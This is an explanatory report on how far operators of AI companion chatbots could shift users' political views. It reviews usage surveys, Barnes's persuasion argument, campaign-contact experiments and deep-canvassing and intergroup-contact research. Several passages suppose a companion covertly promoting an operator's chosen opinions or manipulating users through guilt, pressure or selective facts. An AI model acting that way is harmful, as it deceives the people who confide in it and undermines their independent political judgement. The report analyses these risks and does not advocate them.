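# How much personalized AI companions can shift political views

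## The question and the terms it uses

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person returns to for company, emotional support or everyday talk. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is also a companion when someone uses it this way. The company that runs the system largely decides how it talks, and can change that with an instruction the user never sees. The question is how far whoever runs a companion could shift its users' political views if they wanted to. Political scientists have long asked the same question about newspapers, television and door-knocking volunteers.

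Existing research on persuasion suggests two quite different answers. Campaigns in the United States spend billions of dollars per election cycle on advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and home visits, most of which seem to change very few votes. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on such contact and estimated that its average effect in general elections was about zero. Friends and partners seem to change people's views a good deal more, though this is hard to study because researchers can't assign them at random. A companion has traits of both. Like a campaign, it lets one organization send the same message to millions of people, and that organization may want something its audience doesn't. But it is also available every evening, may have last week's conversation in memory, and will talk about whatever is on the user's mind. Someone who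 thinks of companions as advertising will predict an effect too small to notice, while someone who compares them to a partner will predict a large one.

### How many people use a chatbot for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship run from 4% to 33%, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before starting a month-long trial of AI companionship. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used a system designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to use AI in these ways, and heavy users of AI were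 11 times as likely as others to have done so.

American figures look lower at first. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Far fewer use them for anything personal, with 10% using them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts these two shares at 20% and 7% among adults under 30, and at 2% and 1% among those aged 65 and over.

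Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University, gives a much higher American figure, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its broad definition includes people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves or to role-play situations they might face. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, screened 4,031 adults in May 2026 to find 1,000 who qualified. Of those 1,000, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, 9% had used it for romantic chat and 31% considered it a friend. The 20% who had turned to AI when lonely make up about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The 31% who considered it a friend make up roughly 8%.

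The newest figures concern young people, many of whom have yet to vote for the first time. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in late November by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes children and adults using chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of 11–17s and 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and that 9% of users aged 8–17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 across 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, although in most countries these users were most likely to rate that companionship as middling.

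Perhaps one adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company in the narrow sense, and several times as many have talked to one about something personal. Most of this happens in general assistants. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. Political influence through companions is therefore at least as much a concern with the big assistants as with the specialist apps.

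### Attitudes, preferences, loyalties and votes

"Political views" can mean several things, and in a study one of them may change while the others do not. A policy attitude is an opinion about what government should do, such as whether it should cap rents. A candidate preference is a choice between the people standing in a particular election. Party loyalty is a longer-lasting sense of being, say, a Democrat or a Conservative, and people often keep it even after their party runs several bad candidates. A vote is an act, so it also depends on whether the person turns out.

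Someone who has never thought much about rent caps may well change their mind about them after one good argument. They can still vote for the party they have always voted for, because they care more about immigration or dislike the other side. A ten-point shift on a policy question therefore doesn't imply a ten-point shift in an election.

Persuasion in the strict sense influences people by giving them reasons they can weigh for themselves, whereas manipulation bypasses their judgement through deceit, guilt or pressure. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that there may be no clear line between the two. For example, an AI can mislead by choosing only the true facts that support its case. The paper also notes that AI researchers commonly use "persuasion" for both.

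Persuasion is overt when the AI openly argues for a position, and covert when it leans towards one without telling the user that someone has instructed it to. Both kinds can rest on good or bad reasons, but a user who can't see that the AI is leaning towards a position has less cause to be on guard.

### How experiments measure influence

If people with AI companions had different politics from everyone else, that would show very little about influence, because they also differ in other ways. They are younger, and in the Gallup survey Gault describes, those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, with no way to tell which came first. Randomization deals with this problem. Researchers decide by lot who receives the message and who goes into a control group, which receives nothing or something unrelated. If the groups are large, they start out nearly alike, so any sizeable difference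 afterwards comes from the message.

In an invented example, researchers recruit 2,000 people and randomly split them in half. One half spends ten minutes with an AI that argues for a cap on rents, and the other half, the control group, talks to the same AI about cooking. Everyone then rates the rent cap from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The first group averages 56 and the control group averages 50, so the effect is 6 percentage points on that scale.

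Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. Dividing each study's effect by its own SD makes it possible to compare a study that uses a 100-point scale with one that uses a 7-point scale.

The researchers also ask how people would vote in a referendum on the cap. In the first group 52% would vote yes, compared with 50% in the control group. This difference of 2 percentage points is also an effect, but it measures how many more people would vote yes rather than how far ratings move. It is smaller than the shift in ratings because most people were not close to changing their vote, such as someone who goes from 80 to 86 and would have voted yes anyway.

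Small effects on votes are also hard to tell from luck. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual margin of error is about 2 points either way for the difference in average ratings and about 4 points for the difference in yes votes. The 6-point shift in attitude is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the 2-point shift in votes might be. Measuring the vote effect to within 1 point would take around 19,000 people per group. This is one reason there are many more experiments on attitudes than on votes, and why "no significant effect on votes" sometimes means only that the study was too small.

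If the researchers measure the ratings again a month later and find a gap of 3 points, half the effect has survived, so retention is 50%.

All of this describes a survey experiment, in which researchers pay people to have a conversation they might otherwise never have had. It measures the argument's effect on people who hear all of it. A field experiment measures influence where it would ordinarily occur. Here, a company would switch on the rent-cap argument for a random half of its users, then poll both halves. Most users would probably never bring up housing. If one in ten did, and the argument moved those people by 6 points and nobody else, the average effect across all users would be 0.6 points. Exposure, the share of people the argument reaches, is 10% in this example, while a survey experiment sets it close to 100% by design. Field experiments cost more and tend to find smaller effects,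 but their results are closer to what an operator could achieve.

### Barnes's argument

The best-known case for expecting a large effect comes from the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, who set it out in 2021 in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. It can be put like this:

1. A shortage of personal interaction time is what mainly limits persuasion today.
2. Friends and partners, who do have that time, influence people's views much more than media or campaigns do.
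3. People will spend a lot of time with AIs, as companions, assistants, tutors or therapists.
4. So AIs could have a very large effect on opinions, even if they never become better at persuasion than people are.

The argument is appealing because it assumes little about the technology. An AI would only need to be about as persuasive as an ordinary friend and have a friend's access to the user.

Still, the conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Friends spend time with a person, but they also share that person's life, have a track record of being right or wrong, and can make disagreement unpleasant. If those things account for their influence, a companion could spend as much time with the person without gaining the same influence. The conversations also have to include some politics, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night about work and sleep may never hear it mention taxes.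 Finally, the effects of separate conversations need to last, or at least build up faster than they fade.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these steps. Experiments on campaign contact, and on months of exposure to news and social media, test whether lack of time is what limits persuasion. If months of exposure move people no more than a leaflet does, lack of time alone can't be the limit. Studies of long doorstep conversations, friends and couples test whether close ties influence people more than media do. Whether time with an AI works like time with a person depends on how much a single AI conversation shifts views, and on how much personalization and attachment add. Follow-up surveys show how quickly the effects fade and whether they accumulate. The usage figures above partly support the claim that people spend a lot of time with AIs, but the political effect depends on how much political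 argument comes up in ordinary use. In the Elon survey, only 11% of companion users had ever used AI to explore who or what to vote for.

Barnes also proposed a benchmark for a "moderately" persuasive companion. Developers tailor an AI persona to a particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. The companion then affects the person's opinions about as much as a "fairly charismatic and opinionated" partner would, and whoever controls the companion chooses which opinions it promotes.

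Part of this has already happened. Some people form bonds with chatbots, though far fewer than half the population, and operators can steer what their systems say. The part about opinions is much harder to check, because it compares a companion to a charismatic partner with no figure for how many points such a partner shifts someone's opinions.

A second benchmark in the same essay deserves as much attention, because many people use general assistants for company. It describes an assistant so reliable on everyday matters, where users can check the answers, that there is a 50% chance a user will also trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news. This influence comes from the assistant's reputation for being right and depends little on affection. A general assistant that people also confide in could influence them through both.

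Barnes was fairly doubtful, giving the companion and assistant benchmarks a 30% probability each and calling these "very made-up numbers". They are estimates of whether the technology would be possible, with something like $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AIs became capable of long-range strategic planning, not of how likely companions are to swing an election.

Several of the doubts concern people's resistance to influence. Humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways left to manipulate them. Canvassing in the US has little or no effect. In a review, Barnes found that the measurable effects of propaganda were mostly around 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

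That last figure is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. Party leanings rarely changed in those years, but many of the influences people met pushed in opposite directions, and most got very little of anyone's time. The propaganda effects, too, often came from a few minutes of television a week. Barnes also replies that small effects are to be expected where personal time is so scarce. But this reply assumes that more time would produce more change, which is the point in dispute.

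It is also unclear whether a developer could train a model to change people's views lastingly. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with each person reporting their opinion at the end. A developer could train a model on those reports, but the model would learn to influence what people say right after a conversation, which may differ from what they believe a month later or how they vote. Data on lasting change are slower and more expensive to collect, though Barnes expected this to get easier once people talked to AIs regularly and companies could ask them again later.

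## Why campaign contact and advertising rarely change votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), the most thorough test of whether campaign contact and advertising change votes, estimates an effect of about zero. This contradicts the view of political consultants, and of many political scientists, that campaigns influence how people vote. Kalla and Broockman collected every public study they could find that used randomization, or a close substitute, to measure whether mail, phone calls, home visits, leaflets, television or online advertisements change which candidate Americans support. They found 40 and added nine of their own. In all of them, a real campaign in a real election chose which voters to approach.

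### What the 49 experiments found

Across the 40 existing studies of contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. A campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts if the effect is 0.13 points, and about one in 175 if it is at the top of the range.

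Where the data allowed, the researchers scaled these figures up to describe only the people a campaign reached, so low exposure doesn't explain the result. Most of these voters got the leaflet or the visit and still voted as they would have without it.

Home visits seemed the most likely kind of contact to change votes, because face-to-face conversations also raise turnout the most. But the earlier studies of personal contact were small, and their average effect was −2 points, with a margin of error of more than 3 points. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing group affiliated with the largest US labour federation.

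Seven of the nine studies were randomized. The group wrote to voters and invited them to take paid online surveys, which asked dozens of questions on political, social and cultural matters so that people would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited those who had enrolled and delivered either a political message or a placebo, chosen at random for each household. Both scripts opened in the same way, so the researchers could identify who had come to the door in each group and compare those people. They were then invited to follow-up surveys. The other two studies compared changes over time between voters the group had visited and voters it hadn't, which is weaker evidence.

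The canvassers already personalized their pitch somewhat. They asked which issue was most urgent for the voter's family, described their organization as independent of any party, and then argued for a candidate with that issue in mind.

Personal contact from campaigns had no detectable effect on the vote in randomized experiments with surveys in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The researchers combined questions about vote choice and opinions of the candidates into one score. The average effect was −0.005 SD, equivalent to about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with an interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.7 points. When they pooled their own studies with earlier ones on personal contact, the estimate was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

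The same organization raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. It also raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 by nearly 2 points, so its canvassers weren't simply bad at their job.

### When contact did change votes

Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two circumstances. One was in a few races where a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign had spent heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, for example, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of abortion rights, many of whom didn't realize that the incumbent senator disagreed with them. Mail informing them of his position raised support for the challenger by 3.9 points.

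Working America did something similar in 2016, running experiments early and then concentrating on the kinds of voters who had responded. In North Carolina, a leaflet about the governor's support for a law on transgender people's bathroom use appeared to win over Black voters and put off white voters, so the group took many white voters off its list. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* (2017), a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman estimate that such targeting added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. They warn that these few successes could be flukes because they were picked out from many null results.

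The other circumstance was contact long before the election, followed soon by a survey. Four studies surveyed the same voters again later, and three of those also tested the same kind of message close to election day. The table gives effects in percentage points.

| Study | Early contact, asked soon after | Early contact, asked later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
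| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four early effects were statistically significant, but none of the later ones were. The later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining effect of about 2 points in any one case, but all four were much smaller than the early estimates.

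Campaign persuasion may fail in two different ways. In Texas, the advertisements' effect disappeared within a week in January, about ten months before the vote. The election was too far away to explain this, so the effect must have worn off. The right-hand column also shows that contact close to the election barely worked even at the time. The evidence for this is best in Ohio, where the gap between the August result and the autumn one is larger than chance would easily produce.

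The distinction matters for an AI companion because its operator could have it repeat an argument every evening. Repetition would work well against forgetting, but it would help much less if the argument no longer persuades anyone by October.

### Small effects above zero

Research on advertisements more often finds an effect, though a small one. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a representative sample of Americans watched campaign advertisements or, in the control group, one for car insurance. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by a statistically significant 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7,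 and was not statistically significant.

Coppock and his colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular people, which campaigns hope for when they spend a lot on targeting. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in swing states and elsewhere. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses far more data. Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had paid the company Swayable to test 617 ads on about 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The researchers obtained the complete archive, so unsuccessful ads could not be left out. Right after watching, viewers said how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The average ad raised the score by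 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The interval for the presidential estimate, 0.7 to 1.0, excludes zero.

The archive also shows how much a campaign gains by testing its messages. The standard deviation of advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect, so a fairly good advertisement is about 50% more persuasive than a typical one. The better advertisements were hard to identify in advance, because features such as tone, messenger and emotion helped in one election and not in the next. Whoever runs a companion could test messages on a scale no campaign can match. But if its messages vary in persuasiveness about as much as advertisements do, finding an exceptionally good one would only raise a 1-point effect to perhaps 2 points.

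Hewitt and colleagues expect these effects to be much smaller outside a survey, where people see the advertisements in a different format and the effects have time to fade. Their appendix, in the version that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects, puts the ratio at about 100 to 1, with 1.51 points in a survey corresponding to 0.015 points in the field. They calculated this ratio from an outside estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote, not by testing the same advertisements in both settings, so its accuracy depends on that estimate. Even if the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, a survey result is a poor guide to an advertisement's effect in an election.

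Studies of whole advertising campaigns can't simply compare places with more and fewer advertisements, because campaigns tend to advertise where they expect to do well. Warshaw, Sides and Vavreck explained in Newsday that they dealt with this partly by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market's boundary, which are alike in many ways but receive different amounts of advertising. They estimated from more than 2,250 elections that running 1,000 more advertisements than the opponent gains a candidate about 0.2 points of the vote, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*. A gain that small can decide a very close election. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated that three states would have gone to the other party in the 2000 presidential election if there had been no advertising.

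For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 132 political ads in that time. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice or opinions of Donald Trump. The experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 2.7 points in the margin between Trump and Joe Biden.

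This study resembles companion use more closely than a test of a single advertisement does, because it measures the effect of weeks of repeated exposure. But campaigns showed most of their presidential advertisements to their own supporters and asked for money more often than they tried to persuade, so the study is weak evidence of what six weeks of argument would do.

### How "zero" and "small" can both be right

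Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is zero, but it has a margin of error. A true effect of 0.3 points would fall well within both of their confidence intervals. A single experiment that simply compared how two groups voted would need more than 200,000 people in each group to distinguish an effect that small from zero.

Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 points also depends heavily on one experiment, which measured the effect of mail in a congressional race using vote counts by ward. That experiment is so precise that it carries about 70% of the weight in the average. The incumbent's opponent in that race was weak and, as Kalla and Broockman record in their appendix, did not actively campaign. Recalculating the average from the other published estimates gives about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. This is still a very small effect, though better described as close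 to zero than as zero.

The two kinds of study also differ in timing. Viewers of a test advertisement answer within minutes, whereas many of the field experiments measured support days or weeks later, in the middle of a campaign. An advertisement could easily shift viewers' answers by 0.8 points immediately and have no remaining effect by election day.

The number of votes such effects produce depends on how many people a campaign reaches. Suppose canvassers hold 1,000 conversations in the last weeks before a general election and everyone they speak to votes. With an effect of 0.58 points, about six people switch to their candidate. Each switch also takes a vote from the opponent, so the margin moves by about 12 votes, with a confidence interval from 10 votes lost to 33 gained. At the estimated rate, overturning a lead of 10,000 would take about 860,000 conversations. In the Philadelphia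 primary, by contrast, a thousand conversations would have won over about 110 people, at least for the following week.

Any canvassing operation would struggle to find enough volunteers for 860,000 conversations in one state. An AI companion with a million users there could hold that many in an evening, at little cost. If it were as persuasive as an ordinary canvasser, it might decide a close election while shifting its users too little for them or most researchers to detect. This assumes that nearly all of those users hear the argument and that the true effect is not zero.

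### Where contact works better

Kalla and Broockman's conclusion applies only to the choice between a Democrat and a Republican in an American general election. Most of their new evidence comes from 2016, when few voters were willing to cross party lines. They don't claim that candidates' positions or news coverage make no difference, and they didn't test whether many contacts, each with an effect too small to measure, add up to a larger effect.

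The estimated average effect was 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0) on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a law and no party's name appears beside the options. Some of this evidence comes from actual votes. One mailing experiment, randomized by precinct, covered twelve measures and shifted the vote on ten of them by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

Primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, gave a higher average of 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so this estimate is less certain than the one for ballot measures. Research on television advertising also suggests that persuasion can work in primaries. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections*, estimated that in the 2000 Democratic primary, enough advertising for the average viewer to see about ten advertisements gained a candidate 1.5 points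 if it was positive and about 2.5 points if it attacked the rival.

The most telling comparison between partisan and nonpartisan races comes from North Carolina in 2016. Working America's canvassers argued for the Democratic candidates for president and senator, then handed over literature about the races for governor and state supreme court. Only the court race was nonpartisan. Support for the group's preferred court candidate rose by about 9 points, while the effects in the three partisan races were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 9-point estimate has a wide margin of error, and some people may have answered the survey with the leaflet in front of them. But the clearest effect was in the race without party labels, even though the same canvassers met the same voters on the same day.

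Many of the topics a companion might discuss resemble the court race more than the presidential one, because a user may well have no settled view on a zoning rule, a trade agreement or a little-known local candidate. Evidence that campaigns hardly change votes for president is therefore weak evidence that companions would hardly change opinions on these topics.

### Which of these weaknesses a companion would share

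Kalla and Broockman's explanation centers on party labels. Americans' opinions on issues now line up closely with their party, so most people who follow the label vote as they would have after studying the candidates. An argument on one issue rarely gives them enough reason to vote for the other party. A companion would face the same limit, because the label would still be on the ballot however many good conversations the user had had. To get around it, an operator would have to weaken the user's loyalty to the party, which none of these experiments tried to do.

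Kalla and Broockman also argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have met the main arguments in the news and kept the ones they care about, so a canvasser has little to add. This would explain why early contact works better. A companion has the same problem with well-known candidates, but it can more easily find out what a particular user doesn't know. The Oregon campaign needed a special survey to identify voters who were wrong about their senator, and most people don't answer such surveys. Someone who talks to a companion every day may reveal the same information without being asked. The method still depends on voters who disagree with their own party's candidate on something important to them, and the number of such voters has been shrinking.

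A companion has more time with a person than a canvasser, who gets a few minutes and usually never returns. Barnes's argument depends on lack of time being the main obstacle to persuasion, but the experiments give reason to doubt that it is. Short visits moved people by 11 points in the Philadelphia primary and by nearly 6 in Ohio in August. Visits in Ohio that autumn were no shorter, yet they moved nobody, so lack of time can't be the only obstacle. More time may still help, especially if it allows a different kind of conversation, as in deep canvassing, where canvasser and voter exchange personal stories.

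Distrust of the source also seems to explain only a little of why campaigns fail. The same organization persuaded voters in Philadelphia but not elsewhere. Coppock and his colleagues found that advertisements from outside groups did about as well as those from candidates, and in Hewitt and colleagues' archive no type of messenger was reliably more persuasive. People have good reason to be wary of a stranger who wants their vote, and they may be less wary of a chatbot that has helped them for months. But if distrust explains so little, a companion gains only a little by avoiding it. None of the messengers in these experiments was someone the voter knew well, so the results can't show how persuasive a close and trusted source would be.

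Finally, competition between campaigns can weaken a message, because people who have heard both sides respond less to the way either one presents the issue. The experiments' null results can't be explained by the older theory that each side's advertising works but the two cancel out, because opponents don't know which voters are in the treatment group and so can't aim replies at them. A companion's users would still hear the other side from the news, their friends and rival campaigns, but the companion could respond the same evening and address the user's own doubts. Rival campaigns would also find it harder to reply, because they can see each other's television advertisements but not what a companion tells someone in private.

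## What conversations and close ties between people change

Barnes's argument depends on personal contact changing political views far more than campaigns do. People who believe this tend to draw on three different bodies of research, on ten-minute conversations between strangers, months of contact between groups that distrust each other, and life with a friend, roommate or spouse. An AI companion could hold such a conversation, keep up contact for months and perhaps become something like a friend. But the evidence is much better for ten-minute conversations than for months of contact, and it is weakest for marriage, the tie Barnes's benchmark relies on.

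### Deep canvassing

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing to win support for same-sex marriage. The method became famous through a December 2014 study in *Science*, in which Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a single conversation with a gay canvasser had changed voters' views on same-sex marriage for at least nine months. The journal later retracted the study.

The following May, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, showed that the voters' supposed starting opinions were statistically indistinguishable from those in a national survey, and that the later changes looked like random noise. *Science* retracted LaCour and Green's paper nine days later. According to Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015), one reason was that the paper had misrepresented the payments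 to respondents. LaCour had also not produced the original survey data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not. In Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Broockman credits open data, because the public dataset let outsiders check the results.

After the retraction, nobody knew whether the method worked. In 2015, Broockman and Kalla tested it in Miami, where the same organization and a local partner feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed a first survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. Canvassers then reached 501 of them at home. The researchers had randomly assigned half of the households to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling.

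In the conversation being tested, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see how that experience resembled a transgender person's. At the end, the voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind.

In one experiment, conversations with canvassers raised people's warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had these conversations still felt warmer than the comparison group three months later. Canvassers who were not transgender also increased warmth, so the effect didn't depend on meeting a transgender person.

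The effect on support for the law is less certain. It was absent after three days and three weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in later surveys. With the definition, the gap at six weeks was 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to 6 points out of 100. At three months it was 0.30, but that is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction.

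Broockman and Kalla also showed everyone an advertisement attacking laws of this kind. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them persisted. By the three-month survey, only the conversation's effect remained.

Later experiments confirmed that the method works but found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. The table gives the average effect on an index that combines attitudes to a group with support for policies that would help it. The average includes everyone who came to the door or the phone, even those who ended the conversation early.

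| Conversation | Average length | Effect (SD) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami: transgender people, with video and personal stories | about 10 min | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorized immigrants, with personal stories | 11 min | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Unauthorized immigrants, arguments only | 5 min | 0.02 (not significant) | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, with video and personal stories | 10.5 min | 0.08 | 1 month |
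| Transgender people, with a stranger's story on video | 7.7 min | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, with personal stories by phone | 6.6 min | 0.04 | 1 month |

The immigration experiment is the most informative because it tested canvassing with and without the stories. In both versions, canvassers corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. In the full version, they also talked about immigrants they knew and asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Only the full version had a detectable effect. It raised support for the policies by 0.11 SD after a week and by 0.08 SD, roughly 70% as much, after about four and a half months. The experiment took place in the autumn of 2018, when President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border.

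An effect of 0.08 SD is small. If the SD is 25 points on a 100-point scale, it is 2 points, or 3 points counting only people who began the conversation. Political advertisements often move test audiences by a similar 1 or 2 points, but the effect of deep canvassing is still present months later.

It also strengthened existing support more than it created new support. The share of the proposed immigration policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, while the share they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. All of these conversations aimed to make people more accepting of an unpopular group. None tried to make people less accepting or to win votes for a candidate, where party labels make persuasion harder.

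Barnes's supporters can take some encouragement from this, since a friendly conversation worked where bare arguments failed. But each voter spoke with a stranger only once, so the experiments support a particular way of talking but provide almost no evidence about what a hundred more conversations would add. Within a single visit, conversations about transgender people that lasted ten and a half minutes were no more effective than those that lasted under eight, although the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

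A chatbot can also hold this kind of conversation. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* describes an experiment in which 1,108 American adults talked with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group was 0.12 SD less prejudiced and 0.14 SD more supportive of pro-immigration policies. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Determining whether an AI does this better or worse than a trained canvasser requires a direct comparison.

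### What good listening adds

Kalla and Broockman thought listening was an important reason for these results. They argued that people resist persuasion because changing their minds means admitting a mistake and can feel like giving in to manipulation. A canvasser who is curious about a voter's views and doesn't condemn them makes changing them less threatening. If this is right, AI companions have a great advantage, because a chatbot can listen patiently for as long as anyone wants to talk.

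However, the researchers had never varied the listening separately from the stories. *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) did so in a field experiment with 1,485 Americans, who each had a video call of about ten minutes with a trained canvasser. The calls were about whether unauthorized immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents, according to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*. The experiment randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. Some participants therefore got both, some only one, and some neither.

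The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and it still had an effect five weeks later. Good listening made participants like the canvasser more and think harder about the subject, but the story was just as persuasive when the canvasser listened poorly.

This is evidence against the idea that people will adopt a companion's politics because it listens well. Participants liked the good listeners more, but that did not lead them to agree with them more. Other work also suggests that hearing about another person's life is what matters. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compares several ways of using stories and reports support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experience of someone in the other group. An AI has no immigrant relatives to talk about, but it may not need them, because in the earlier experiment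 a stranger's story on video worked about as well as the canvasser's and voter's own stories.

Listening could still help an operator in a way this experiment couldn't detect. Every participant had agreed to a ten-minute call, so the bad listeners had as much time to tell their story as the good ones. Outside an experiment, people stop talking to someone who doesn't listen. A companion that listens well may keep a user for a year and get many more chances to tell stories, even if listening doesn't make any of them more convincing. Ten minutes may also be too short for goodwill to turn into trust.

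### Months of contact between groups

If spending time together were enough to change political attitudes, it should do so when people from hostile groups share classrooms, teams or bedrooms. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s as the contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and concluded that the question was more or less settled in its favor.

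Paluck, Green and Green (2019) disagreed in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. Only 5% of those studies were experiments, and in the others, less prejudiced people may have been more likely to seek out contact. The new review included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the result at least a day after the contact began. Its search, which also covered more recent work, found 27 such experiments.

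These experiments still appear to support the hypothesis strongly, but they may overstate the effect of contact. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons, by 0.39 SD on average, about five times the effect of the later deep canvassing experiments. However, the larger studies tended to find smaller effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished. Three of the experiments had a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit beforehand to how they will analyse the data. Their average effect was 0.016 SD, compared with 0.45 SD for the others.

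Three studies are too few to settle anything, especially when they differ so much. The Miami canvassing experiment used ten-minute conversations. In the second study, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria 16 weeks of computer lessons, in either mixed or single-religion classes. The mixed classes did not change prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination. The third study followed Norwegian military recruits who lived alongside immigrants for eight weeks. The Miami experiment involved the shortest contact, yet it was the only one with a clear effect on attitudes. It was also the only one in which someone was trying to change them.

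The evidence on adults is also thin. Paluck and colleagues found no experiment that tested racial or ethnic contact among people over 25, although most voters are older than that.

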